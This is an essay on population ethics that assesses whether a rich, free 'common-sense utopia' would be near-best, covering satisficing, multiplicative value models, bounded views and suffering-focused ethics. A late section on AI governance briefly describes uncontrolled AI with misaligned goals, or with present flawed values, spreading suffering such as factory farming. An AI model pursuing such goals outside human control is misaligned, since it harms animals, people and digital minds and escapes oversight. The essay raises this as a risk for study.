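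The intuition in favour of the guaranteed utopia is hardest to dismiss when the alternative is a gamble at very long odds. On views that count value in proportion to resources, a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is far better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that such views can seem fanatical. Someone could reject this gamble and still accept the 60–40 one, for example by giving common-sense utopia a value of 0.3, but a future with that value isn't mostly-great.

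### Whether to trust the intuition

Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that the intuition is probably wrong, partly because people have often failed to notice what is wrong with their societies. Since the rise of agriculture, most people have lived with some combination of slavery, the subjugation of women and cruel punishments, and often even the victims didn't see these as wrong. Today farms keep tens of billions of animals a year in misery, which may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing. If we can live with wrongs on this scale without noticing them, we could also miss one in a description of an appealing future.

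This argument is weaker against common-sense utopia than against the present, because the description of that utopia rules out most familiar wrongs. But a society could fit the description and still contain wrongs it doesn't mention. For example, people might own digital minds that enjoy their work. There would be little suffering, but owning a being with moral status might still be wrong. If digital minds instead had full voting rights, they might soon outnumber humans and run society, which would be a disaster if human values have some special importance. A broadly liberal society could also ban the most valuable goods because people think them unnatural or a threat to order, much as most countries now ban most recreational drugs.

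Moorhouse and MacAskill also suspect that our psychology misleads us. People often think one more thing would make their lives nearly perfect, then get it and find there is still plenty to improve. A future that seems just within reach may look near-best for the same reason. After living in it for a while, we might say it was much better than the old world but could still improve a great deal.

It isn't clear that the later judgement would be the better one. A woman who moves to a bigger house may start to notice real faults in it, or she may just have stopped appreciating it, and we can't tell which from her raised expectations. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that the comparison with personal ambitions has limits, since a future could lose most of its potential value without anyone ever becoming discontented. For example, few people today feel that society would be better just because it had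 more members.

Scale is another reason for doubt. Nobody can picture a hundred billion happy people, and the best feasible future might contain billions of times as many. We may refuse the gamble partly because both futures feel enormous. An easygoing liberal could reply that she understands the numbers but doesn't think value keeps growing with them. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue formally that few plausible moral views support this reply, so the intuition alone is fairly weak evidence that common-sense utopia is mostly-great.

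### Satisficing

Someone who admits that a much better future is possible can still deny that we have a duty to bring it about. In ethics, this is a form of satisficing. The economist Herbert Simon used the word for a way to save effort, in which people take the first option that is good enough instead of comparing them all. A woman selling her house might accept the first offer above a certain price because waiting for a better one would cost more than it was likely to gain. This is still a way of maximising, once we count the cost of the search. (Psychologists have also studied whether satisficers are happier than maximisers, which is a separate matter from whether satisficing is right.)

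The philosopher Michael Slote went further in 1984, arguing that it can be reasonable to settle for a good-enough option even when a better one is freely available. In one of his examples, a hotel manager gives a free cabin to a poor family whose car has broken down outside. She looks for a cabin that is large enough and in good repair, not for the best one available. In another, a fairy-tale hero who can have any wish granted asks only that he and his family be comfortable for the rest of their lives.

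Slote's examples appeal to common sense, but in both there may be ordinary reasons for settling for less than the best. The manager saves time, and the hero may think great wealth would spoil his family. If the manager instead had the keys to both cabins in her hand, knew which cabin was better, and gave the family the key to the worse one for no reason, she would still have helped them, but it would be harder to say she did nothing wrong.

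In *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, Bradley (2006) raises a general objection of this kind to the view that people need only produce a good enough outcome, not the best one they can. Bradley examines several forms of this view and argues that all of them let people bring about a worse outcome in order to prevent a better one. For example, suppose any future worth at least 0.5 is good enough, the world is on course for 0.9, and a man presses a button that holds it at 0.5 forever. The rule permits this, even though he gains nothing and lowers the value of the future by 0.4.

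Defenders of satisficing have tried to allow people to do less than the best only when they have a good reason. *You Can't Get Away With Murder That Easily* defends one proposal, under which an outcome is not good enough if the person could have achieved a better one without giving up anything of real personal importance. The man loses nothing by leaving the button alone, so he can't justify pressing it. But passing this test doesn't guarantee that an outcome is good enough.

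Chappell's *Willpower Satisficing* offers a more complete rule, and the blog post *Satisficing by Effort* (2011) sketches an early version. The rule limits how much effort morality can demand and requires people to do as much good as they can within that limit. More exactly, an act is permissible if and only if it does at least as much good as every alternative that takes no more willpower than the greater of the limit and the amount the act itself takes.

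Suppose the limit is 5 units of willpower. Doing nothing takes 0 units and leads to 100 units of good. A small campaign takes 4 and leads to 120, while a heroic campaign takes 9 and leads to 200. People must run at least the small campaign, and the heroic one is admirable but optional. They may not commit an act of sabotage that takes 1 unit and leads to 60, because doing nothing would do more good. Chappell's rule therefore blocks Bradley's objection without requiring the heroic campaign.

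Slater, in *Satisficers Still Get Away with Murder!*, argues that satisficing by effort still has worrying implications. One difficulty for any such rule is that some people need great willpower just to behave decently. A man in a rage might find it extremely hard not to attack his rival, but we don't think this makes the attack permissible. Chappell would raise the limit on required effort for people who care too little about others, so they couldn't use their vices as an excuse. He sets the limit using a separate theory of how much moral concern a person needs to avoid blame.

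### What "good enough" can mean

When people call a future good enough, they may mean that we would be glad of it, that it would be permissible to settle for it, or that it is nearly as good as possible.

The case for being glad of common-sense utopia is very strong, even if far better futures are possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that futures like it would be wonderful in absolute terms, even if a gamble on something better would be preferable. Moorhouse has also warned that measuring futures as fractions of the best feasible one can make a world with a tiny fraction sound barren, although its joy, freedom and discoveries would be real. Our own world might have only a tiny share of the possible value even without any of its harm and pain.

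Whether we may settle for such a future depends on how much people would have to sacrifice to improve it. The article *Satisficing* points out that, by common-sense standards, giving 50 per cent to charity is better than giving 5 per cent, but nobody has to do it. That seems right largely because the larger gift is such a big sacrifice for the donor. If people could improve common-sense utopia only through generations of hardship, they might be entitled to stop, but if machines could do the work with almost no burden on anyone, Chappell's rule would require the improvement. The rule would never let people block an improvement for no reason.

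Even if people may stop at a good-enough future, they can still have good reason to improve on it. Chappell (2020), in *Deontic Pluralism and the Right Amount of Good*, argues that the main insights of maximising, satisficing and scalar consequentialism are compatible. On the scalar view, acts are better or worse, but none is required. A society could therefore stay in common-sense utopia without being blameworthy, while having most reason to aim for something better.

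The claim that common-sense utopia is nearly as good as possible is much harder to defend. Satisficing can't support it, because a theory of what people may do doesn't measure how much value they leave unrealised. Refusing the 60–40 gamble supports only the weaker claim that common-sense utopia is mostly-great, and only if the intuition behind the refusal is reliable. Abundance and freedom don't establish the stronger claim either, because the share of possible value they secure depends on how much scale matters.

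## The view that a wonderful future could still lose most of what was possible

Moorhouse and MacAskill think that even a rich, free and happy society would probably miss most of the value humanity could have achieved. To support this, they describe how a single serious mistake could remove most of a future's value, and they examine which of the main types of moral view imply that a wide range of futures would be close to the best.

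They call a view easygoing if many of the likely futures come close to the best feasible one by its standards, and fussy if very few do. For example, a view on which fewer than 1 per cent of futures are mostly-great would be fussy. The test covers only futures in which people try no harder than they do today to bring about whatever is best, so it doesn't measure how much extra effort would help. Even if mostly-great futures are very rare by this test, a society that worked hard to find out what is good might still reach one.

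### Mistakes that wealth doesn't prevent

A rich society still has to decide how many people there should be. Suppose it can support 10 billion people with a wellbeing of 90 each or a trillion people with a wellbeing of 5 each. On the total view, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, the small population is worth 900 billion and the large one 5,000 billion, so choosing the small one loses 82 per cent of the possible value. A critical-level view counts only wellbeing above a certain level and subtracts any shortfall. If that level is 10, the small population is worth 800 billion and the large one minus 5,000 billion. Either choice is therefore a terrible loss on one of these views.

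The first settlers of other star systems will face a similar problem, because they may take control of nearly all the resources that anyone will ever have. If the fastest claimants keep what they reach, a handful of people could own most of those resources. If everyone alive gets an equal share, many of the resources would go to people who waste them. Some environmentalists would rather leave most of the cosmos as a nature reserve, which others would see as giving up nearly everything worth having. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that such issues often have no option that guarantees a great outcome on most reasonable moral views.

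Some mistakes are harder to spot, such as discounting the future merely because it is later. If people discount it by 2 per cent a year, everything after the first 200 years gets less than 2 per cent of the weight in their decisions, even if their civilisation will last a million years.

### Five scores multiplied together

Moorhouse and MacAskill use a simple model to show how much one mistake could matter. They score a future from 0 to 1 on several factors, which might include happiness, autonomy and diversity, then multiply the scores to get the future's value. In one example the scores are 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, but their product is only 0.021 because of the 0.03.

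To see how common good futures would be, they draw each score independently at random, with every number between 0 and 1 equally likely. The average score is then 0.5, and with five factors the average future is worth 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile is worth only 0.034. One at the 99.9th percentile is worth about 0.48, and only about 1.6 per cent of futures reach half that value.

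Moorhouse and MacAskill treat the 99.9th percentile as the best feasible future in this model, although their definition uses the 99.99th. A future at the 99.99th percentile is worth 0.64, and only about 0.6 per cent of futures are mostly-great by that standard. The correction helps their case, because 0.6 per cent fits their example of a fussy view, whereas the uncorrected figure of 1.6 per cent narrowly misses it.

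It also shows how much the choice of percentile matters. A future worth 0.3 in the model has 63 per cent of the value found at the 99.9th percentile but only 47 per cent of the value found at the 99.99th, so it is mostly-great on one definition and not on the other. The effect is far larger if a few unlikely futures are vastly better than the rest. If there is a 1 in 5,000 chance that new physics will let people create a billion times as much value, the best feasible future is one in which that happens, and every other future is almost worthless in comparison. If the chance were 1 in 20,000, those futures would lie beyond the 99.99th percentile, and the percentages for all the others would stay the same.

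### Whether the scores should multiply

If we average the five scores instead of multiplying them, about 62 per cent of futures are mostly-great. So the model's low share of mostly-great futures is largely due to multiplying the scores. But near-best futures are rare under every rule in the table below, which uses the 99.99th percentile throughout.

| How the five scores combine | Value of the best feasible future | Mostly-great futures | Near-best futures |
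|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplied, with independent scores | 0.64 | 0.6% | 0.03% |
| Multiplied, with all five scores equal | almost 1 | 13% | 2% |
| Fifth root of the product, with independent scores | 0.91 | 35% | 0.3% |
| Averaged, with independent scores | 0.92 | 62% | 0.4% |

Moorhouse and MacAskill support the view that a world's value is the product of several factors with cases in which one flaw spoils everything else. A world of happy, free clones could fall far short of the ideal because it lacks diversity, and so could a world of happy, very diverse engineered drones. Moorhouse and MacAskill also note that wealth is distributed roughly as if it were the product of several factors. But that is evidence about how people get rich, and we can learn little from it about how good a world is.

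Their most persuasive case is a person whose life is excellent in every way except for chronic pain. They suggest that her wellbeing may be much closer to that of a median life than to that of the best lives today. This may well be right, but it supports a weaker claim than the model does. If pain lowered one of her scores from 1 to 0.1, multiplying the scores would remove nine-tenths of her life's value, and many people would think she had lost much less.

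If a complete failure on one factor would make a future worthless, its value could be the product of its scores, but it could also be the fifth root of that product. With the fifth root, a score of 0 still brings the total to 0 and all futures rank in exactly the same order, but 35 per cent of them are now mostly-great. The rules differ only over gambles. Someone who multiplies would give up a future that scores 0.5 on everything for a gamble between a best feasible future and extinction, as long as the chance of the best feasible future was above 5 per cent. Someone who takes the fifth root would want a chance of at least 55 per cent. Examples of ruinous flaws can't be used to settle which rule is right, because both rules rank futures the same way. The choice depends on which gambles are worth taking, and there most people's intuitions favour the fifth root, the more cautious rule.

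The assumption that the scores are independent is also doubtful. A society that thinks carefully about digital minds will probably think carefully about population and space too. If all five scores were always equal, the average future would be worth 1/6 instead of 1/32, even though each score would still average 0.5. Real futures are probably somewhere between these two cases.

An easygoing liberal might object instead that scores near 0 should be less likely than scores near 1, because abundance and freedom would prevent the worst failures. If no score ever fell below 0.8, about 95 per cent of futures would be mostly-great even with multiplication. The argument therefore works only if disasters on single factors are fairly common in rich and free societies. The examples of population and space show that such disasters are possible, but not how often they would happen.

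Critics have also complained that the scores can't be negative, so every future in the model is better than extinction. Moorhouse says in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, an online Q&A with readers, that he and MacAskill left bad futures aside to keep the argument focused, not because they think such futures are very unlikely. The model also has no obvious place for them, since multiplying two negative scores would give a positive one.

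### How much the argument implies

If humanity could survive and still lose most of the value it could have achieved, improving the future might do more good than preventing extinction. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) illustrates this with an 80 per cent chance that we survive this century and a future worth 10 per cent of the best feasible one if we do. If the best feasible future has a value of 1, removing every threat to survival would add 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 in expected value. Making the future as good as possible if we survive would add 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, or 36 times as much. If the figures were 99 per cent and 1 per cent instead, the second gain would be almost 10,000 times the first.

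Some readers think the argument has stronger implications than this. If there are hundreds of factors, they say, a near-best future could be worth 10²⁰ times as much as the average one, and working on survival would hardly matter in comparison.

But this compares the average future with a perfect one. With 100 factors, the average value in the model is 0.5¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. Hardly any future does well on all 100 independent factors, so the best feasible future is worth only about 8 × 10⁻³⁰, and the average is roughly a tenth of that. Nearly all of the average comes from futures beyond the 99.99th percentile, so it is a poor guide to what will probably happen. The median future has less than a hundred-trillionth of the value of the best feasible one.

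Other critics draw the opposite conclusion, that extreme fragility would make it less worthwhile to improve the future. If a society gets dozens of factors wrong, correcting one still leaves it with almost nothing. A tenfold improvement might only raise its value from a ten-billionth of the best possible to a billionth, whereas preventing a disaster in a world on course for the best would save nearly everything. This is a good reason to pay more attention to the possibility that value isn't so fragile. The objection is weaker if there are only about five factors, because some societies will get four right, and correcting the last could then be worth a great deal.

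MacAskill thinks the strongest objection to his priorities is that we may not know how to improve the long-term future. He therefore says only that improving it is about as important as ensuring survival, not that it comes first.

### Views on which more is always better

A model with made-up scores can't tell us what plausible moral views are like, so Moorhouse and MacAskill also examine the views themselves. They begin with linear views, on which value has no upper limit and grows in proportion to the resources available. Classical utilitarianism is the usual example. On a linear view, each large region of space adds to the total independently of what happens elsewhere, so the value of a future is roughly

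value = share of resources used × average efficiency,

where an efficiency of 1 means that people put the resources to the best possible use.

Most futures would lose most of the possible value because they would be too small. Even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only a 20-billionth of the total. A much larger civilisation could still fall short by using its resources inefficiently. If it used 80 per cent of the available resources with an efficiency of 0.6, it would achieve only 48 per cent of the possible value.

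Moorhouse and MacAskill think the value people could get from a given amount of resources has a fat-tailed distribution, in which a few uses are far better than almost all the others, much as a few books sell far more copies than the rest. On a linear view, there is probably one arrangement that produces the most value for the resources used. It could be as large as a planet that lasts for an age, or as small as a computer the size of a sugar cube that runs a brief, simple experience of bliss. The best possible future would contain as many copies of that arrangement as people could make. A society of free and happy people who use their resources in other ways might get only a small fraction of the possible value.

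Moorhouse and MacAskill's evidence for the fat tail comes partly from reports of extreme experiences. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy that love brought him, and Fyodor Dostoevsky said something similar about the bliss he felt in connection with his epilepsy. They suspect both men of exaggerating, but they also cite a survey in which more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

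This is fairly weak evidence for a claim about how whole galaxies could be used. Intense experiences aren't always valuable, and the people surveyed weren't comparing how much energy or matter each experience used. The better reason to expect a fat tail is that human brains are all very similar, so the experiences we know about are probably a small part of what is possible.

Moorhouse and MacAskill add that someone who is unsure whether the tail is fat should still expect a fat-tailed distribution. Suppose the best use of resources is equally likely to be twice or a thousand times as good as an ordinary one. On average, it is then about 500 times as good, so much more is at stake. But there is still an even chance that an ordinary use has half the value of the best, in which case a civilisation that used all its resources in ordinary ways would be mostly-great.

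On linear views, then, the target seems very small, if only because hitting it requires using most of the reachable galaxies. Many people reject these views because they rank gambles at very long odds above a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Moorhouse replies in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* that ranking a gamble highest doesn't commit anyone to taking it. That may remove the worry about what to do, but anyone who thinks the gamble is worse than the guaranteed utopia needs a different view of value.

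### A limit on the value of the universe

One alternative is to set an upper limit, so that each further good thing adds a little less than the one before. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that whether a modest civilisation could then get close to the limit depends on what the limit applies to.

If it applies to the universe as a whole, we have to count what other civilisations do too. Moorhouse and MacAskill think there are very likely a vast number of them, because the universe is probably far larger than the part we can observe and may be infinite. Humanity could then make only a tiny difference to the total. A curve is nearly straight over a short enough distance, so over the range that humanity can affect, value would still grow almost exactly in proportion to resources.

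Suppose humanity can add at most a millionth of what already exists elsewhere. On one simple curve with an upper limit, using half our resources well would give us 50.00001 per cent of the value we could add. The limit therefore makes almost no difference to us, and the view is as fussy as a linear one.

This argument depends on how much value there is elsewhere. If humanity is alone, the limit on value could greatly change how we rate our own future. But if the universe already contains enough good to reach that limit, nothing we do could improve it. Every happy future would then be exactly as good as extinction, and it would make no sense to ask what share of the possible value a future has.

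### A limit on what humanity adds

The limit could instead apply only to the difference humanity makes, whatever exists elsewhere. If the limit is low enough, a common-sense utopia might get most of the way to it. For example, if the limit is 1 and such a society is worth 0.8, all the other galaxies together could add only another 0.2, however well people used them. This will seem about right to people who think a wonderful solar system is already nearly as good as things can get.

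Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that a view of this kind can be easygoing, but they think it has unacceptable consequences. One is that it can favour a plan that is worse for the universe. Suppose a coin toss determines whether other civilisations create 0 or 10 units of value. Under plan A, humanity adds 10 units either way, so the universe ends up with 10 or 20. Under plan B, humanity adds 21 units if the others create nothing and 1 unit if they create 10, so the universe ends up with 21 or 11. Plan B seems clearly better, since it offers an even chance of 11 or 21 rather than of 10 or 20. But because the view limits how much humanity's contribution can count, raising that contribution from 10 units to 21 may count for less than raising it from 1 to 10. If so, the view favours plan A, which violates the decision-theoretic principle of stochastic dominance.

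How bad this is depends on why we care about humanity's contribution. It looks perverse if the aim is only to make the universe better. But a father who cares more about his own children than about strangers isn't confused, and some people may care about humanity's future in a similar way.

A view that limits the value of humanity's contribution can limit good and bad things separately, or subtract the bad from the good and then apply the limit. If it limits them separately, even a tiny amount of suffering can prevent a future from being mostly-great, so the easygoing version must subtract first. On that version, a future with a million galaxies of misery and just enough galaxies of happiness to balance them exactly would be worth 0, the same as extinction. If a common-sense utopia around one star would be near-best on its own, adding it would make this whole future near-best too, although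 hardly anything about it would have changed. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this scale tipping.

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng originally proposed a way to avoid scale tipping, which is to multiply people's average wellbeing by a number that grows with the population but never passes a certain limit. One extra star would barely change the average across millions of galaxies, so the value would hardly change either. But this view would still be linear in practice unless it left out other civilisations.

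Views that limit how good a future can be, but not how bad, can also favour extinction. In one illustration, Moorhouse and MacAskill give the worst feasible future a value of −10,000, where the best is worth 1 and extinction 0. A 99.99 per cent chance of the best future with a 0.01 per cent chance of the worst is then worth 0.9999 − 1 = −0.0001, slightly worse than extinction. Adding a lower limit would avoid this result. But if a world was already terrible enough, the view could then favour a coin toss between vast further misery and enough happiness to make up for the existing misery.

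Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that an easygoing view is unlikely to be right, because only a narrow range of views are easygoing and all of them have serious problems. The narrowness is a weaker reason than the problems, which are real. But every known view of how to value whole populations has some implication that most people find hard to accept, and linear views have the problem of long-odds gambles. Someone who is very confident that common-sense utopia is at least mostly-great could reasonably accept the problems of an easygoing view instead.

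In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse describes an easygoing position that he considers coherent. Someone might want her own part of the world to be as she likes it and the rest of the future to contain nothing she finds morally repugnant, but not care whether other galaxies contain anything she values. He thinks such positions are harder to defend than they appear, but not hopeless.

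### A limit that comes from variety

Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026) presents a newer proposal, which MacAskill is developing with the philosopher Christian Tarsney. On this view, a life adds less value the more similar lives already exist. Forethought says this puts an upper limit on total value, because there are only so many kinds of experience.

A universe filled with copies of the single most efficient experience would be close to ideal on some linear views, but on the Saturation View it would have lost nearly all the value it could have had. Common-sense utopia would do better, because people there live in many different cultures. Whether it would be mostly-great depends on how much of the possible variety a hundred billion humans could cover, and nobody knows how to measure that. If other civilisations also count, and beings in them have already lived lives very like ours,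 our lives may add almost nothing.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that nobody benefits from this variety. If a thousand people have the same wonderful day in different cities and never hear of one another, the day is no less wonderful for any of them. MacAskill answered that the claim is about the pattern of value in the world, not about anyone's experience. *The Reified Referent* takes Thornley's side and argues that valuing a pattern nobody experiences means inventing an imaginary person who enjoys it. The objection is strong for anyone who thinks a world can be better only if it is better for someone. But many people also feel that a universe of identical lives would be missing something, and to accept the objection they would have to explain that feeling away.

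### Views that reject the scale

Unlike the views described so far, person-affecting views often provide no way to work out what share of the possible value a future has. On these views, an outcome is better only if it is better for somebody, so creating a happy person doesn't improve the world, although it does no harm either.

Suppose we can have no child, a child with a wellbeing of 5, or the same child with a wellbeing of 8. Someone with a person-affecting view might say that having no child is exactly as good as having the child at either level. But then having the child at 5 would be exactly as good as having her at 8, which is clearly false, since she is better off at 8. To avoid this, someone with this view can say that having no child and having a child can't be compared.

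The scale for whole futures assumes that any two prospects can be compared. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this assumption very substantive and say that further work should look at what happens without it. Their conclusion that most plausible views are fussy therefore doesn't cover views on which many futures can't be compared.

Some people also deny that small benefits to many people can together outweigh a great loss to one. They may think that no number of pleasant afternoons could make up for even a one-in-a-trillion chance of one person's death by torture. They would then refuse every gamble that carries such a chance, however small, so the gambles that define the scale could not be used to work out how much they value a future.

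These views remove much of the argument from scale, but they aren't easygoing in Moorhouse and MacAskill's sense, since they don't imply that many futures come close to the best. A person who sees no gain in creating extra happy people won't count common-sense utopia's small size as a flaw, but she can still find serious flaws in it, for example if its members own digital minds.

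## The view that remaining suffering decides the matter

Someone who sees no gain in creating happy people may still care intensely about people who are miserable. Suffering-focused ethics is a family of views that give priority to preventing suffering. On some of these views, misery so rare that most people never encounter it could spoil an otherwise excellent future.

The usual test case is Ursula K. Le Guin's short story *The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas* (1973). Omelas is a joyful city with no king and no slaves. In one of its basements, a starving child sits alone in the dark. All the citizens know the child is there and that the city's happiness depends on its misery. No one may say even a kind word to the child, and if anyone let it out and looked after it, everything good about Omelas would end that day.

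Young people who have seen the child often go home in tears or in a rage. Over the following weeks or years, most of them find reasons to accept the bargain. For example, they tell themselves that the child has been afraid for too long to benefit much from being freed. A few people leave the city, each on their own, and never come back.

Leaving doesn't help the child, so the people who walk away may be objecting to their own part in the bargain more than to the state of the city. Someone could think Omelas is a good place overall and still refuse to live off a child's misery. In common-sense utopia nobody's happiness depends on anyone else's misery, so people could relieve whatever suffering remained while giving up much less. Their failure to do so would be harder to excuse, but that doesn't determine how much the suffering reduces the overall value of the utopia.

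### How much suffering should count

Suppose Omelas has 10,000 citizens with a wellbeing of 100 each, and the child's wellbeing is −1,000. If happiness and suffering count equally, the city is worth 1,000,000 − 1,000 = 999,000. If suffering counts ten times as much, the city is still worth 990,000. Omelas would be worse than an empty plain only if suffering counted more than a thousand times as much as happiness.

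The political theorist Jamie Mayerfeld argued in *Suffering and Moral Responsibility* (1999) that relieving suffering matters more than promoting happiness. This extra weight alone would condemn Omelas only if it were enormous. But Mayerfeld also denies that lifelong bliss for any number of people could justify allowing one person's lifelong torture.

A central claim of Magnus Vinding's book *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2020) is that no amount of happiness can outweigh extreme suffering. Brian Tomasik leans towards a similar view about agony so bad that the victim, while in it, would accept no reward for letting it continue. On this view, if the child's misery is that bad, Omelas is worse than nothing, however many happy citizens it has.

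Hardly anyone seems to care only about suffering. Lukas Gloor comes close in *Tranquilism* (2017), where he proposes that an experience is bad only to the extent that the person having it craves a change, so a contented person loses nothing by missing out on pleasure. But he offers this as an account of what makes experiences good or bad, and leaves room for other values. In *Can Biotechnology Abolish Suffering?* (2017), Pearce calls himself a negative utilitarian and says that preventing pain should always come before creating pleasure. He also hopes that our descendants will be blissful, so for him happiness could presumably still decide between two worlds with equal suffering.

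The views differ on whether Omelas, or an otherwise perfect world in which one person has one headache, is better than a world with nobody in it.

| View | Omelas | Perfect world with one headache |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering gets extra weight | Better than an empty world, unless the weight is enormous | Better than an empty world |
| No happiness outweighs extreme suffering | Worse | Better |
| Only suffering counts | Worse | Worse |

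### Counting goods and bads separately

Suffering can spoil a vast future even without being given special weight if a low limit applies separately to good things and bad things, as in the view mentioned earlier. A simple formula shows how little suffering this takes.

Let *n* units of good be worth *n*/(1 + *n*), and let *n* units of bad subtract the same amount of value. If common-sense utopia is one unit of good, it is worth 0.5. Nine units are worth 0.9, and no amount of good is worth more than 1.

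Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a mixed future, which has 10 units of good and 1 of bad, with a pure future, which has 5 units of good and no bad. If we value n units at n/(n + 1) and count good and bad separately, the mixed future is worth 10/11 − 1/2 = 0.41 and the pure one is worth 5/6 = 0.83. If we subtract the bad from the good before applying the formula, the mixed future has 9 net units and is worth 0.9, which puts it ahead of the pure future's 0.83.

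The gap remains however large the civilisation grows. With a billion units of good and one of bad, separate counting gives just under 1 for the good and subtracts 0.5 for the bad. The total is just under 0.5, which makes this vast civilisation slightly less valuable than a common-sense utopia around a single star. Joint counting, which subtracts the bad from the good before assigning a value, gives it almost 1.

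Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a civilisation spread over all 10²² stars that humanity could reach. In their example, the future is no longer mostly-great if one part in 10²² of its resources, about one star system's worth, goes towards bad things. To show how small this fraction is, they apply it to global wealth of $400 trillion and get less than a ten-millionth of a cent, though the correct figure is about four millionths of a cent.

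A linear view allows much more suffering. Even if suffering counted a thousand times as much as happiness, a civilisation could devote about one part in 2,000 of its resources to suffering and still be mostly-great, provided it used the rest perfectly.

People who rate common-sense utopia more highly have to be even stricter about suffering. If it is worth 0.8 instead of 0.5, it must contain four units of good. One unit of bad still lowers the total by 0.5, but that unit is now only a quarter of a star system's worth of suffering. In general, placing a small society closer to the limit on good reduces the amount of misery needed to approach the limit on bad.

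Separate counting also seems to give suffering extreme weight, but when there is a lot of suffering, it gives almost no weight to reducing most of it. Suppose a million star systems are full of misery and all the others are happy. The bad then subtracts almost 1 from the future's value, leaving about 0.000001. Ending the misery in half of those million systems would add only another 0.000001, while ending it in the last remaining system would add 0.5.

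Removing the limit on how bad things can get would solve this problem, since each miserable star system would then lower the future's value by as much as the one before. But one unit of bad could cancel the value of every happy star system within reach, and two units would make the future worse than extinction.

Joint counting avoids such extreme sensitivity, but it allows the scale tipping described earlier, where one extra happy star can turn a worthless future into a near-best one. The figure of one part in 10²² follows from the shape of a curve, so it isn't evidence about how bad suffering is. Someone who finds the figure absurd has reason to doubt the low limit or the separate counting, but can still believe that extreme suffering matters enormously.

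### Where suffering could remain

An article from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours argues that we should expect future societies to commit atrocities by default. Nearly all past societies committed them, and it would be suspicious if they had stopped just before our time. The article adds that recent atrocities show that extreme suffering can exist alongside great abundance. Wealth makes suffering easier to prevent, but people still have to notice it and care.

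Wild animals pose a problem even for common-sense utopia, a society in which the Earth is a natural paradise but its animals suffer very little. A female cod can lay millions of eggs in a year, and in a stable population only about two of her offspring survive to breed. If very young fish can suffer, a restored ocean would contain a vast number of short lives that end in starvation or being eaten. To have both a natural paradise and so little suffering, people would have to interfere with nature on a huge scale, which many lovers of wilderness would hate.

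Space settlement could multiply the problem if people took ecosystems with them. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that some suffering-focused views would consider widespread settlement of other stars a moral catastrophe, no matter who settled them. Environmentalists who want to keep the cosmos as a nature reserve would agree. But they might be delighted to find a distant planet covered in jungle, while someone whose priority is preventing suffering would probably hope it was lifeless.

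Digital minds could suffer in far greater numbers, if they can suffer at all. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that they can't, on the grounds that biological drives and feelings have an evolutionary origin and large language models have no equivalent of them. Pearce doubts for other reasons that any conventional computer will ever be conscious in an interesting way, but his doubt rests on a highly speculative theory of consciousness.

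The evolutionary argument is strongest for the systems it discusses. It is weaker for a detailed simulation of a human brain, or for a machine that engineers deliberately equip with something like hunger and fear. Even a small chance of suffering matters when the numbers are large. If a trillion digital minds have miserable working conditions and there is a 1 per cent chance that such minds can feel anything, the expected number of sufferers is ten billion, more than the number of people alive today. (If digital minds can't feel anything, they can't be happy either, and a future full of them would lose most of its appeal for anyone who cares mainly about experience.)

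A society might also notice suffering and decide to allow it out of respect for autonomy. If one person in a million suffered in a common-sense utopia of a hundred billion people, that would be 100,000 people. Some of them might have a curable illness but refuse treatment for religious reasons, or because they think their melancholy is part of who they are.

Respect for autonomy is a good reason to leave a competent adult alone, but it doesn't extend easily to anyone else. A mother who refuses treatment for her daughter's pain isn't exercising the daughter's autonomy, and a hobbyist who runs a cruel simulation on his own computer isn't exercising the autonomy of the beings in it. The more freedom a society gives its members in private, the harder it will be to protect beings who are entirely in someone else's power. The child in Omelas, who never agreed to anything, is an extreme example.

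### A blind spot in AI governance

*The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* (jonleighton and david-veldran, 2026) points out that our own values already permit a great deal of suffering, whereas people who worry about imperfectly aligned AI usually hope its values will be close to ours. It presents a paper that sorts the risks of large-scale suffering from AI into human misuse, uncontrolled AI with misaligned goals, and uncontrolled AI that shares the flawed values of present societies.

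They think people have especially overlooked the last category. Because most people now accept factory farming, an AI in this category might make it more efficient and more widespread. The AI might also create new human lives that include severe chronic pain, as many existing lives do, or lock in current attitudes. A developer could copy today's values into an AI without error and still get these results.

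The argument undermines one way of defending the conjecture that a slightly misaligned AI would produce a utopia. If the AI's values are close to those people hold now, the future may well look marvellous to them, partly because they overlook the same suffering the AI does. An AI whose values are close to what people would endorse on reflection is less of a worry, provided that reflection would lead them to care about animals and digital minds. The paper describes possible dangers, but jonleighton and david-veldran don't say how likely each one is.

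They ask policymakers and developers to assess how AI systems affect suffering, to keep humans responsibly in control, and to cooperate across borders. That work has barely begun for animals. In *The Animal Gap in AI Governance*, Stewart reports that he and Ronen Bar analyzed intergovernmental AI frameworks and found that the frameworks almost always leave out animals' interests. The few that mention animals usually treat them as resources for people or as parts of an ecosystem.

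Such proposals don't require anyone to think that only suffering matters. *The Case for Suffering-Focused AI Governance* leaves room for other moral concerns, and Sotala and Gloor (2017) argue that many value systems share an interest in preventing severe suffering on an astronomical scale. That shared interest is much less useful for judging a good-enough future. Almost everyone would want to prevent suffering on that scale, but they may still disagree about whether one miserable child spoils a city.

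### The case against negative utilitarianism

In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out that if only suffering counts, a ruler who could kill everyone painlessly would have a duty to do it. The philosopher Toby Ord makes the same kind of objection in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, and adds that, as far as he knows, no mainstream philosopher has ever supported negative utilitarianism.

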